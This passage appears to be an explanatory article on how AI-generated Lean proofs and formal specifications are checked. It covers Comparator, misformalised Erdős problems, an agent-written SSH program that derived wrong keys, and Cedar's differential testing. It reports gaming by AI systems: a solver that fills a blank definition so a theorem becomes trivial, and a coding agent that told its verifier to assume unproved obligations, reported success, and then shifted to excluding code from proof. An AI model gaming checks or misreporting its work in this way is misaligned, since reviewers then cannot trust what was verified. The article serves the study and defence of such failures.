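| Comparator | Isolates the submission and compares its statement with a trusted copy | The sandbox is safe |

All four also assume that the formal statement means what the user thinks it means.

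The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. An earlier edition described Comparator as necessary only in high-risk settings such as proof marketplaces. The current edition recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious.

A model can produce a misleading proof without any sophisticated attack. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a thread opened by Rute (2025), Niels Voss recalls that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid because they relied on a bug in an old version of Lean, in which a failed proof search could silently insert `sorry`. Printing the axioms would have revealed the `sorry`.

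Comparator had a predecessor with the same design, *SafeVerify*. SafeVerify compares a compiled submission with a compiled target, checks the axioms and replays the submission's own declarations through the kernel. The user is responsible for compiling the submission safely. The benchmark *OEIS Open* (2026) ran both tools on the same proofs. Comparator accepted every proof that SafeVerify had accepted, except those for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. The choice between the two tools therefore seems to matter little for ordinary submissions.

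### What the user still has to trust

A pass from Comparator depends on several things being right:

- Lean's logic, and the kernel that implements it;
- Comparator itself and the exporter;
- the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware;
- the libraries that the trusted file imports, and the build settings;
- a machine on which nobody has already compiled the submission, since doing so could have altered the trusted file;
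- the theorem statement.

Using separate machines or containers satisfies the fifth condition. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical conjectures, the model has full control of one container and could alter its copy of Lean or of the statement. Comparator runs in a second container with clean copies of both, and neither container has network access.

The kernel has been less dependable than its small size suggests. In August 2026, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Three of the five did not affect Comparator, some of them because they required a hostile program to run in the same process as the kernel. The other two could still be exploited after the proof was exported, so users needed a second kernel to be safe. A second kernel is not always enough. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), released in September,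 fixed three more bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Nanoda had accepted the false proof built on one of them.

Lean's developers responded by encouraging many independent checkers. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner counts 36 and describes con-leche, a checker that is itself formally verified. He also writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unasked. More checkers reduce the risk from the first item on the list but not the last, because they all check the same statement.

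### A statement with a blank in it

Some tasks ask for an answer as well as a proof, so the trusted file leaves a definition blank. One of the documentation's examples asks for a number greater than 37:

```
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

A solver can define `large` as 38 and prove the theorem. This is harmless because the theorem contains everything the user wanted of the number. The other example asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true:

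```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

`Prop` is Lean's type for propositions. The author of the task wants `True` or `False` in the blank. Proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to `True` amounts to proving it, and proving that it is equivalent to `False` amounts to refuting it. But a solver can write this instead:

```
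def ChallengeSolution : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
```

The theorem is now "the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true," which takes one step to prove because every proposition is equivalent to itself. Comparator correctly accepts the submission under its own rules, and would do so even if the hypothesis were false. The blank has the right name and holds a proposition, the proof uses no forbidden axioms, and the kernel finds no error.

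This is a very small example of the problem with generated specifications. The trusted file fixes the whole statement except one word, and the solver chooses that word to make the theorem easy. Preventing the solver from changing the rest of the file doesn't stop this.

Leaving a definition blank does not always have this effect. In a programming task, the blank definition is the program, and the theorem specifies what the program must do. If the theorem states the complete sorting contract, for example, any function that meets it will satisfy the user. The Riemann example goes wrong because the theorem does not require the answer to be `True` or `False`.

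An additional verifier therefore has to check the answer against the unwritten requirement. Lean FRO says that solutions with blank definitions always need one, and that it may be a person. For a yes-or-no question, a short script could confirm that the blank contains `True` or `False`. Other questions need judgement. Joseph Myers pointed out in the October thread that the answer to one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has many legitimate forms. A reviewer then has to decide whether a formula answers the question or merely restates it.

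An open conjecture can be posed without the blank. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an AI prover whose developers fix the conjecture and accept a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. They chose SafeVerify partly because it supports this. The solver still decides which of the two to prove but has no part in writing either statement.

### Böving and Rute on extracted statements

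Comparator needs a trusted statement, and in the October thread Rute asked what to do when a proof comes without one. He was thinking of developments that are thousands of lines long, were written partly by models trained with reinforcement learning, and might contain subtle tricks. He suggested a program that would take the name of a theorem, extract its statement and the necessary definitions from the AI's files, and save them as a challenge file, so that people would have to read only that file.

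Böving objected that generating challenge files from an untrusted source "seems like an easy trap for correctness", because the tool assumes that the challenge file is always trustworthy. Rute thought this assumption would often fail anyway. He expected many challenge files to contain mistakes, and many proofs never to have had a challenge file. In those cases, he wrote, the best one could hope for was to extract a challenge from the solution afterwards.

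Böving is right that the comparison in step three gives the user almost no information when the statement was copied from the submission, because the two will match. The extracted file is still a generated specification, whatever its name. Rute's case is that Comparator's other steps will still find gaps, extra axioms and invalid proofs, and that a person will have much less to read. The file becomes a reference specification, and earns the word "trusted", only if that person reads the statement, understands it and agrees that it is the intended theorem.

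Events have supported Rute's forecast. The audit of CLEVER found that half of the benchmark's reference specifications were arguably wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the headline theorem in its Lean code, in a folder called `ComparatorChallenges`, is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that this theorem was the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Comparator could easily have assumed it was.

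Extraction also helps less when the statement itself is long. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file with the theorem statement imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, and according to Xena about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem says. Yet Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

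### Ways to get an independent statement

Rute suggested a compromise in the same thread. If the theorem is easy enough to state, someone can restate it without looking at the submission, make that version the challenge, and then use the submitted result to prove it. Suppose a model submits a proof that there are infinitely many primes, using its own definition of a prime:

```
theorem submitted : ∀ n, ∃ p, n < p ∧ MyPrime p
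```

The reviewer writes the challenge with Mathlib's definition instead:

```
theorem goal : ∀ n, ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := sorry
```

To get from one to the other, someone has to prove that every number satisfying `MyPrime` also satisfies `Nat.Prime`. If the model defined primes correctly, this proof takes a few lines. If its definition admitted every odd number above 1, the proof would fail because 9 is odd but not prime. The reviewer doesn't need to read the model's definition, and anyone can write the connecting proof, because Comparator checks the complete proof against the reviewer's statement. This applies the earlier check that s_gen implies s_ref to a theorem.

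Rute proposed in December 2025 that the community write the challenge files for well-known open problems in advance, using only Mathlib's definitions where possible. He warned that these files could contain errors too. But a statement written before the proof can't have been tailored to it, and many people have time to examine the statement.

The Riemann hypothesis soon provided an example. Mathlib already contained a short definition of it: wherever the Riemann zeta function is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is one half. Elliot Glazer remarked in the December discussion that people had scrutinised this definition thoroughly. An AI-written proof of 175,187 Lean modules appeared on 20 November 2026. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, checked it against a separate challenge file that contains five statements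 and imports only Mathlib. By that evening, con-leche had confirmed that all five statements matched, and con-leche and nanoda had both accepted the full proof. Anyone who wants to know what the proof established can read Mathlib's definition and the others it relies on, without reading the proof itself.

Most theorems are not famous enough for this. Timothy Chow observed in the same discussion that it is considerably harder to check that Lean has validated an arbitrary lemma from a preprint, because the average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean statement matches the one in the preprint. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* asks for a Lean expert to confirm any statement that isn't already in Mathlib.

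*TAIL* (Vergo, 2025) proposes a template for AI-generated proofs that separates the statement and its definitions from the proof from the start. Rute liked the separation, but he thought Vergo's checks, which relied partly on banned keywords, would let false proofs through and reject good ones. The template also made a referee read definitions that only the proof used. Vergo then proposed keeping the layout and leaving the soundness checks to Comparator or a similar tool. The template makes the statement easier to review, but the AI may still have written that statement.

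### The lean-eval benchmark

When Rute asked in December 2025 who used Comparator, nobody who replied was using it routinely. It now ships with Lean, and the Lean project's own benchmark relies on it entirely. For this benchmark, LeanEval's *Lean Eval*, people submit hard mathematical problems, and the organisers review each statement before adding it. The software then generates a separate workspace for every problem, with these files:

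| File | Contents | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| `Challenge.lean` | The theorem statement | Benchmark |
| `Solution.lean` | A fixed link that passes the submitter's theorem to Comparator | Benchmark |
| `config.json` | Comparator's settings, such as the permitted axioms | Benchmark |
| `lakefile.toml` | Build settings and library versions | Benchmark |
| `Submission.lean` and the folder `Submission/` | The proof and anything it needs | Submitter |

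The rules in LeanEval's *Submit* enforce this division without detecting edits. The server starts from a clean copy of the workspace and adds only `Submission.lean` and the Lean files in the `Submission` folder. It ignores everything else in the submission, so a model's changes to `Challenge.lean` have no effect. In Tan's training run, by contrast, each program arrived with its contract, and the two contracts had to be compared afterwards. Once LeanEval's workspace is assembled, Comparator checks the proof with both Lean's kernel and nanoda. The leading system on the public leaderboard, from Axiom Math, has solved 264 problems.

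Submitters may also use several large outside libraries in their proofs, but problem statements may not import them. This keeps those libraries out of the part that people have to trust.

The benchmark requires more trust than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, some problems have blank definitions, and LeanEval scores these by Comparator's verdict alone, although Comparator's documentation calls for a further reviewer. These problems are only as reliable as the theorems that constrain the blanks. Second, the organisers acknowledge using Claude Code, Codex and the prover Aristotle to prepare many of the problems, and some statements import definitions from the AI-written library that Axiom used for finite simple groups. A submitter can't change these statements, but a model that misreads a problem could have helped to write it.

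## Erdős Problem 124: a correct proof of a different statement

LeanEval's organisers settle each theorem statement before any model tries to prove it. Erdős Problem 124 had the same safeguard, because contributors to a Google DeepMind project had stated it in Lean before an AI system proved that statement in November 2025. The proof was correct, but it did not answer the question that four mathematicians had asked in 1996.

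Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed over a thousand problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has been collecting them on erdosproblems.com since 2023. DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project is an open collection of problems stated in Lean, many of them from Bloom's site.

On the evening of Friday 28 November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev chose several open problems, set Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, to work on them and went to bed. Alexeev writes in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post of 5 December on Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog, that he woke to an email saying Aristotle had resolved Problem 124. Erdős had listed the problem as open in two collections published in 1997. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev announced the news on X, writing "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute", as quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle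 claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

On 30 November, Anh Nguyễn (2025) brought the news to the Lean community's forum in a thread titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Buzzard replied that "before everyone goes crazy", somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was right. Bloom confirmed the same day that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But he added that Erdős had asked two versions, and that Aristotle had solved the easier one.

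### Two versions of the problem

Both versions start with a list of different whole numbers, called bases, that are each at least 3. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

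| | Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, 1996 | Erdős, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Powers allowed for base *d* | *d*^*k* and above, for any fixed *k* of at least 1 | 1, *d*, *d*² and so on |
| Extra condition on the bases | No number above 1 divides them all | None |
| Powers of 3, 4 and 7 (with *k* = 1) | 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, … | 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, … |

The 1s make the 1997 version easy. Put all the allowed powers in increasing order, and let *x* be any one of them. The powers before *x* add up to at least *x* − 1, for the following reason:

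1. If the powers of *d* before *x* are 1, *d*, …, *d*^(*m* − 1), they add up to (*d*^*m* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
2. The next power, *d*^*m*, has not come up yet, so it is at least *x*. Base *d* therefore contributes at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
3. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, so all the bases together contribute at least *x* − 1.

Suppose the powers before *x* can make every number from 0 to their total *T*. Adding *x* to each of those numbers gives every number from *x* to *x* + *T*. Since *x* is at most *T* + 1, there is no gap between the two ranges. Repeating this step reaches every whole number, not just the large ones. Mathematicians already knew the general principle as Brown's criterion.

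Without the 1s, each base contributes one less. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the calculation then guarantees only *x* − 4 instead of *x* − 1, so there can be gaps, such as 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8. The 1996 conjecture is that the gaps eventually stop, which this argument can't prove. The 1996 version also needs the extra condition, because if every base were even, no odd number could be a sum. The 1997 version doesn't need it, because adding a 1 makes an even sum odd.

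### Where the difference entered

Erdős himself changed the problem's conditions when he restated it for the 1997 collections. Bloom's website used the later wording, although it also cited the 1996 paper, and the Lean file followed the website.

The Lean file did contain a separate mistake. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the project's own paper, the statement originally had an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the theorem held without it.

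The 1997 wording may not have been an error. Bloom speculated that Erdős knew the easy solution, meant to ask the harder version and wrote it down wrongly. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, the 1997 question was intended as written and had an easy answer. Lahiri's rule that only the user can say whether a specification is correct can't settle this, because Erdős has died.

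Most of the checks described so far would have missed the difference, because finding it required reading the 1996 paper. Comparator confirms that a proof matches the trusted statement, and this proof did. A second Lean version written from the same web page would have matched the first, and a faithful translation back into English would have matched the page.

People looked for a mistake because the proof was so short. Bloom wrote on his site's forum that he would normally suspect such a short proof of missing some subtlety, since Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li ought to have found it themselves. Lean had ruled out an error in the proof, so the natural place to look was the statement. Bloom also warned against giving much weight to the 30 years the problem had been open. As far as he knew, nobody had seriously tried to solve it in that time, and he had just put it on the site and moved on.

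Those involved settled the matter quickly. Alexeev wrote on the forum that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version. Bloom proposed keeping the problem open with a corrected statement and recording the easier version as solved, and Alexeev agreed. The current Lean file, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, has a separate theorem for each version. It credits the easier one to Alexeev using Aristotle and the other, as a conjecture, to the 1996 paper. In Lean, the two differ only in a `0` that becomes `k`, the condition that `k` isn't 0, and one clause about common divisors. A reviewer who didn't know the history would have had no reason to object to either statement.

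### Writing the statement by hand

Shortly before this, Alexeev had worked with Terence Tao, Wouter van Doorn and two AI systems on part of Problem 367. According to a participant's account excerpted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Aristotle completed the Lean proof, but Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits".

This prevents a prover from choosing an easy theorem. It would not have helped with Problem 124, where the prover had no part in the statement, and it doesn't protect against human mistakes. Alexeev admits to an off-by-one error in a statement of Problem 56 that he had corrected himself. Mathematicians had refuted that conjecture in 1994 with a counterexample that has a parameter equal to 212. When Alexeev tried to formalise their work, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with parameters as small as 2, because the published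 conjecture had left a hypothesis implicit. Aristotle also exposed a typo in Problem 480, where somebody had written `m ≠ 0` instead of `n ≠ 0`.

He concluded that such *misformalisations* were more common than he had expected. In Rute's December 2025 discussion of standards, Alexeev called them the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat, and asked for the community's guide *Did you prove it?* to cover them by name. Bhavik Mehta replied that the guide's last section already discussed them, but agreed that they deserved more emphasis. Most of the other proposals in that discussion, such as Elliot Glazer's proposed website for accepting or rejecting proofs of one famous conjecture, make it easier to tell whether a proof matches a statement. They do not settle who should decide whether the statement is the right one.

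### How Google DeepMind's collection vets statements

Formal Conjectures now has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. An expert in both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review each contribution. Most of the recent contributors write with AI tools, and reviewers also use language models to compare the Lean text with its source.

The project has two further safeguards. Contributors prove simple facts about each new definition to check that it behaves as expected, and these supporting statements make up 36% of the collection. Provers also regularly try to prove or refute every statement in the collection. *Formal Conjectures* reports that people who inspect the results mostly find misformalisations rather than new mathematics. Contributors had fixed 291 misformalisations by the time of the paper.

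| Source of the error | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | 252 | A definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the endless zeros above its degree |
| An unstated convention | 23 | A question meant for large *N* covered every *N* |
| The source itself | 16 | Problem 918 |

Problem 918 is a similar case. It asks for an infinite graph in which certain smaller parts need only a limited number of colours. One of Erdős's papers treats that number as an upper limit, while another appears to require exactly that many colours. A draft of the Lean statement used the exact number, and people noticed the discrepancy only after trivial solutions were found, one of them by DeepMind's prover AlphaProof.

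The count of errors in the source may be low partly because they are harder to find. A prover may refute a statement within hours if a slip in Lean makes it false. But when the source gives a different but sensible question, someone who knows the literature has to notice the error, unless the answer is suspiciously easy.

The project also changed how it states problems that ask for an answer. It used to leave a blank in yes-or-no questions, which allowed the trick described earlier for the Riemann hypothesis. Now the file states the conjecture, and a solver proves either the conjecture or its negation. Where the answer is a number, the file specifies what kind of number it must be. Otherwise, a solver could complete `1 / 2 * 2 =` with either 0 or 1. Lean uses both sides of an equation to determine what kind of numbers it contains, and division of whole numbers rounds down, so the kind of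 number the solver supplied could change the value of the left side.

Some errors still get past these checks. The researchers audited 100 statements from the first numbered release, a mixture of solved research problems and simpler supporting statements, and found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were still valid problems and no easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only those three could give a prover undeserved credit. The error rate is far lower than in CLEVER, where half of the references were arguably wrong. But the sample contained no open problems, and errors in solved problems should be easier to find because there is a known proof to compare them with.

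The collection is most useful when a statement was written before its proof. In 2026 mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, and Lean proofs of the statements already in the collection confirmed both. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also uses the collection's statement, changing only things like imports and notation.

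### FrontierMath Erdős

Even when every statement is sound, the number of problems an AI system has solved depends on which statements people count. Google DeepMind ran its AlphaProof Nexus agent on the 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, and it resolved nine. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark paper that Bloom wrote with Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI, points out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously solved four. It had proved only a variant of Problem 138. For Problem 741, it refuted the claim under one definition of "density" and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third.

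For their own benchmark, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the site's 652 open problems and decided which version of each to use. He had long done similar work for the site, working out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated unclearly (Quanta Magazine, 2026). When a problem had several possible versions, he took the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. Under this rule, he would have chosen the 1996 version of Problem 124. One famous problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number instead of one conjecture with the answer left blank.

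Fifty of the 68 Lean statements come from Formal Conjectures. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them against the original problem. He is well placed to judge what a problem means, but spotting an error in Lean code takes a different skill. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that "we are not Lean experts, and so errors may exist". As of the announcement on 1 September, Epoch AI was looking for more experts to review the statements.

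Bloom chose among the available variants of the 50 existing statements, and the benchmark otherwise relies on the earlier review. If the audit's rates applied to these statements, about seven would be unfaithful and one or two would be too weak. These estimates are rough at best, because the audit covered easier material and Bloom's selection may have removed some faulty statements.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, and Epoch AI's list of solutions doesn't mention any faulty statements. Bloom has also written informal explanations of the five solutions that GPT-6 Astra found in Epoch AI's own attempts. Writing them also tests the statements, because a mathematician who works out what a proof does is likely to notice if it answers the wrong question. By contrast, the first Problem 124 proof would have taken him only a few lines to explain, which was the warning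 sign that it proved a different statement.

### A one-line statement and a long list of definitions

Two large Lean proofs from autumn 2026 show how much the difficulty of checking a statement can vary. In September Anthropic published a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by AI agents under one researcher. The theorem itself fits on one line of Lean:

```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
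```

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anyone who can read the symbols can compare it with the familiar theorem, so it hardly matters who wrote it. Some mistakes in the statement would also make it impossible to prove. Without `a ≠ 0`, for example, it would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

Being short isn't enough, though. Problem 124 is almost as short as Fermat's claim and just as elementary. But mathematicians have repeated Fermat's claim for centuries and agree on what it says, while hardly anyone had looked at Problem 124 since 1997.

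Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. Its theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, and the list depends on thousands of lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard's argument that the proof is itself evidence for the definitions works well for definitions that are too narrow or describe the wrong group. If the file defined one of the sporadic groups incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list and no proof could exist. The argument works less well for definitions that are too broad. If one of the infinite families on the list included groups that don't belong there, the theorem would be easier to prove. It therefore makes sense for someone checking the definitions by hand to look first for any that are too broad.

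## An SSH program that passed its proofs and derived the wrong keys

Someone had to know the history of Problem 124 to see that its Lean statement formalized the easier question. With software, you can sometimes discover that a specification is missing something by running the program against a program that other people wrote. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an error found this way after every proof had passed.

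Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had coding agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. He used GPT-5.5 at first and later Claude Opus 4.8. He gave general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the agents' code, contracts or proofs. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, which works much like Dafny, proved all 49,280 obligations in the collection, including 1,190 for a program that implements SSH.

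### Two fields in the wrong order

SSH is the protocol people use to log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *SSH Transport Layer Protocol*, the public standard, set out how the two computers agree on keys. An exchange of messages leaves both with a shared secret K and a hash H of what they exchanged. Each side then derives its keys from K and H, using a different letter for each key. For the key that encrypts data from client to server, the letter is C:

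```
standard:  HASH(K || H || "C" || session_id)
agent:     HASH(K || "C" || H || session_id)
```

The symbol `||` joins pieces of data end to end. Any change to a hash function's input gives an unrelated output, so the agent's program derived the wrong keys.

GNATprove had proved only that the SSH program was free of run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow, access outside an array and use of uninitialised data. The correct and incorrect versions join the same four pieces into a string of the same length, so swapping two of them creates no such error. No postcondition specified what the key should be, and adding one might not have helped, because the agent wrote the contracts and could have put the same wrong order in it.

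The error stayed hidden for most of the connection too:

1. Both sides compute K and H, which does not involve the derived keys.
2. The server signs H and the client checks the signature, so this step doesn't involve them either.
3. Each side announces that it will switch to the new keys. It sends this announcement under the old settings.
4. The next message uses the derived keys.

The first three steps succeeded against OpenSSH, the widely used SSH program, but the first encrypted packet did not decrypt correctly.

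Testing against OpenSSH could expose the error because other people had written OpenSSH from the public standard, without the agent's misreading. If the agent's program had connected to a second copy of itself, both ends would have derived the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked. Knight and Leveson found that independent programmers sometimes make the same mistake, but OpenSSH has to work with many other SSH programs, so someone would have noticed a wrong field order in its code long ago.

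A successful connection does not show that a client is secure. A client that skipped the signature check in step 2 would still connect to an honest OpenSSH server, and the fault would matter only when an attacker impersonated the server. Philipp notes that none of his protocol programs has a proof of security, and suggests adding a verifier designed for protocols.

### What the agent did when feedback was weak

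Published test data exposed a second error, this time in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The code packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest size of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. All the proof obligations and the official test cases for the smallest size passed, and only the test cases for the larger sizes failed. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the FrodoKEM proofs also covered only run-time errors, so it is closer to the SSH case, where the specification was missing.

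The agent also took shortcuts. When it couldn't prove some obligations in an early module, it told the verifier to assume they were true and reported success. Philipp caught this in review and added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent began excluding code from proof in many places instead. He couldn't ban exclusions entirely because GNATprove can't analyse some necessary code, such as network access, so limiting them depends on the instructions and on human review.

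Philipp concludes that an agent will weaken the requirement if that is easier than improving the code, and that it is only as trustworthy as the feedback it receives. He asks for checks that don't rely on the wrong assumption that caused the error. Where he could, he also turned vaguer goals into tests that clearly pass or fail. For example, cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because an attacker could otherwise learn about the key by timing the code. A contract about results can't express this, so he added timing tests that the code had to pass.

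### Cedar: a proved model and a tested program

Philipp could test against OpenSSH because it already existed. Amazon itself wrote the second implementation of Cedar, its authorisation language. Applications use Cedar policies to decide who may do what. One policy might let people edit their own to-do lists, and another might forbid interns from creating lists.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the two versions, a specification written as a short, readable program in Lean and the production code in Rust. For the part that evaluates policies and decides requests, the Lean version has 897 lines and the Rust version 4,877. The team proved seven properties of the Lean version. One is that if any "forbid" policy applies, Cedar denies the request. Another is that a policy accepted by Cedar's validator, which checks policies for mistakes in advance, never causes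 a type error when it runs.

This resembles de Moura's advice to use a simple program as the specification for a fast one, except that Amazon tests whether the two agree instead of proving it. The team judged that the tools for proving Rust code correct could not yet handle a program like Cedar. Every day, they generate millions of random policies, sets of data and requests, run both versions on them and compare the answers. They also test some properties directly on the Rust code, especially in parts such as the parser that have no Lean version.

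| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Writing the Lean validator and proving properties of it | 4 |
| Comparing Rust with Lean on random inputs | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 |

When the two versions disagree, someone still has to work out which is wrong. In one case it was the specification, which rejected the valid internet address `::`. In another, the two versions measured the length of a string in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it was likely to confuse users. *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language itself, adds that the tests force the team to keep the Lean specification up to date.

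Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The tests were very unlikely to generate such an input, but the team found the bug when they tried to prove that the Lean validator always terminates. Two others, in the Rust evaluator, would have shown up only on inputs the tests didn't produce. Most of the rest were in areas the tests did not cover, such as malformed policies.

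How useful the tests are therefore depends largely on how they choose their inputs. In a typical run of one early generator, 35.5% of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false", which exercises very little code. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* that the team's handwritten generator took about six months to reach a working draft and has needed constant maintenance since. They derived a new generator automatically from a formal description of valid policies and proved properties of its output. For example, with suitable settings, at least 27% of the generated schemas (definitions of an application's users, resources and actions) allow more than one kind of request. Such proofs ensure that the inputs are varied, but the tests still compare Rust with Lean on only a sample of possible inputs.

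*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) proposes avoiding the sample by generating the enforcement code from the specification, with a proof that the two correspond. This requires a less expressive policy language. Neither design can check whether the specification expresses what its writers wanted. If Amazon's developers misunderstood a requirement and wrote the same mistake into Lean and Rust, every comparison would agree. The proved properties would catch some of these mistakes. For example, a proof would fail if the mistake let a "permit" policy override a "forbid" policy.

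### Grading specifications against records

Cedar's tests mainly use the specification to check the program, but engineers can also use records of a running system to check the specification. Before Amazon deployed another verified authorisation engine, described in *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, its engineers compared the engine with 10^15 production samples to make sure the specification matched what the system really did. *HoldSpec* (2026) cites a project that checked records of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework against a specification and found six bugs.

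*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses such records to grade specifications that models write for real systems. The specifications are in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may move from one state to the next. It checks whether a specification has valid syntax, runs without errors, satisfies properties that experts wrote and reproduces recorded behaviour.

*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (Dubray, 2026) shows how much the last check can add. Four Claude models each specified a simple operating-system lock that only one thread can hold at a time. All four specifications passed the first three checks. For the last, Dubray replayed 28 recorded steps, giving each specification the state before a step and the action taken, then comparing its answer with the recorded state afterwards. The specifications matched between 6 and 25 of the steps.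 Six steps changed nothing, so a specification whose lock never changed state would also match 6.

Some failures are due to the replay as well as the specification. Claude Fable 5's specification released the lock when run from the beginning but never during replay, because it relied on an extra variable that the records did not contain.

A companion study, *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026), applied the method to the payment software in Dubray's own restaurant. Claude models had written this software, which keeps the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company Finix in agreement. Seven models read the code and specified it in three forms: a plain JavaScript function, JavaScript in a more elaborate style of Dubray's called SAM, and TLA+. Each model made five attempts at each form. The table gives the average share of 101 recorded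 steps that the specifications reproduced.

| Model | Plain function | SAM | TLA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.8% | 0% | 79.6% |
| Mistral Large | 97.0% | 79.6% | 34.5% |
| Devstral | 92.7% | 58.2% | 65.7% |
| Leanstral | 87.7% | 64.6% | 47.5% |

The plain function was best or tied for every model. Many of the losses in the other two columns came from specifications that would not load or run properly, so they don't show that the model got the system's behavior wrong. Haiku's SAM specifications, for example, contained mostly correct logic but never executed it. Other specifications did get the behavior wrong. All five of Mistral Large's plain functions left out the rule that the software should normally treat a payment as declined if Finix approves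 less than the customer owes.

A perfect score means the specification describes the recorded behaviour, including any bugs. To score 100%, a specification had to reproduce two recorded scenarios in which the software accepted $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid.

It took a separate audit to find the bugs. Claude agents built a model of the whole payment process, and a model checker tested it exhaustively against properties such as "no successful charge goes unrecorded with no means of recovery". The properties held under ordinary conditions but not when Dubray allowed further kinds of failure. The audit found seven gaps. In the most serious, staff cancel a payment while the request to create it is still on its way. There is nothing to cancel yet, so the payment still appears on the terminal, and the customer can pay for an order that the register shows as cancelled.

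### An emulator with the same misreading

All 101 records came from an emulator, a program imitating Finix's service, which was written by the same author and models as the payment software. Dubray then sent a request to Finix's own test server and repeated it with the same identifier. The server rejected the duplicate, as expected. The emulator had put the original payment's identifier in the part of the reply that the software reads, but Finix's server put it in a different part.

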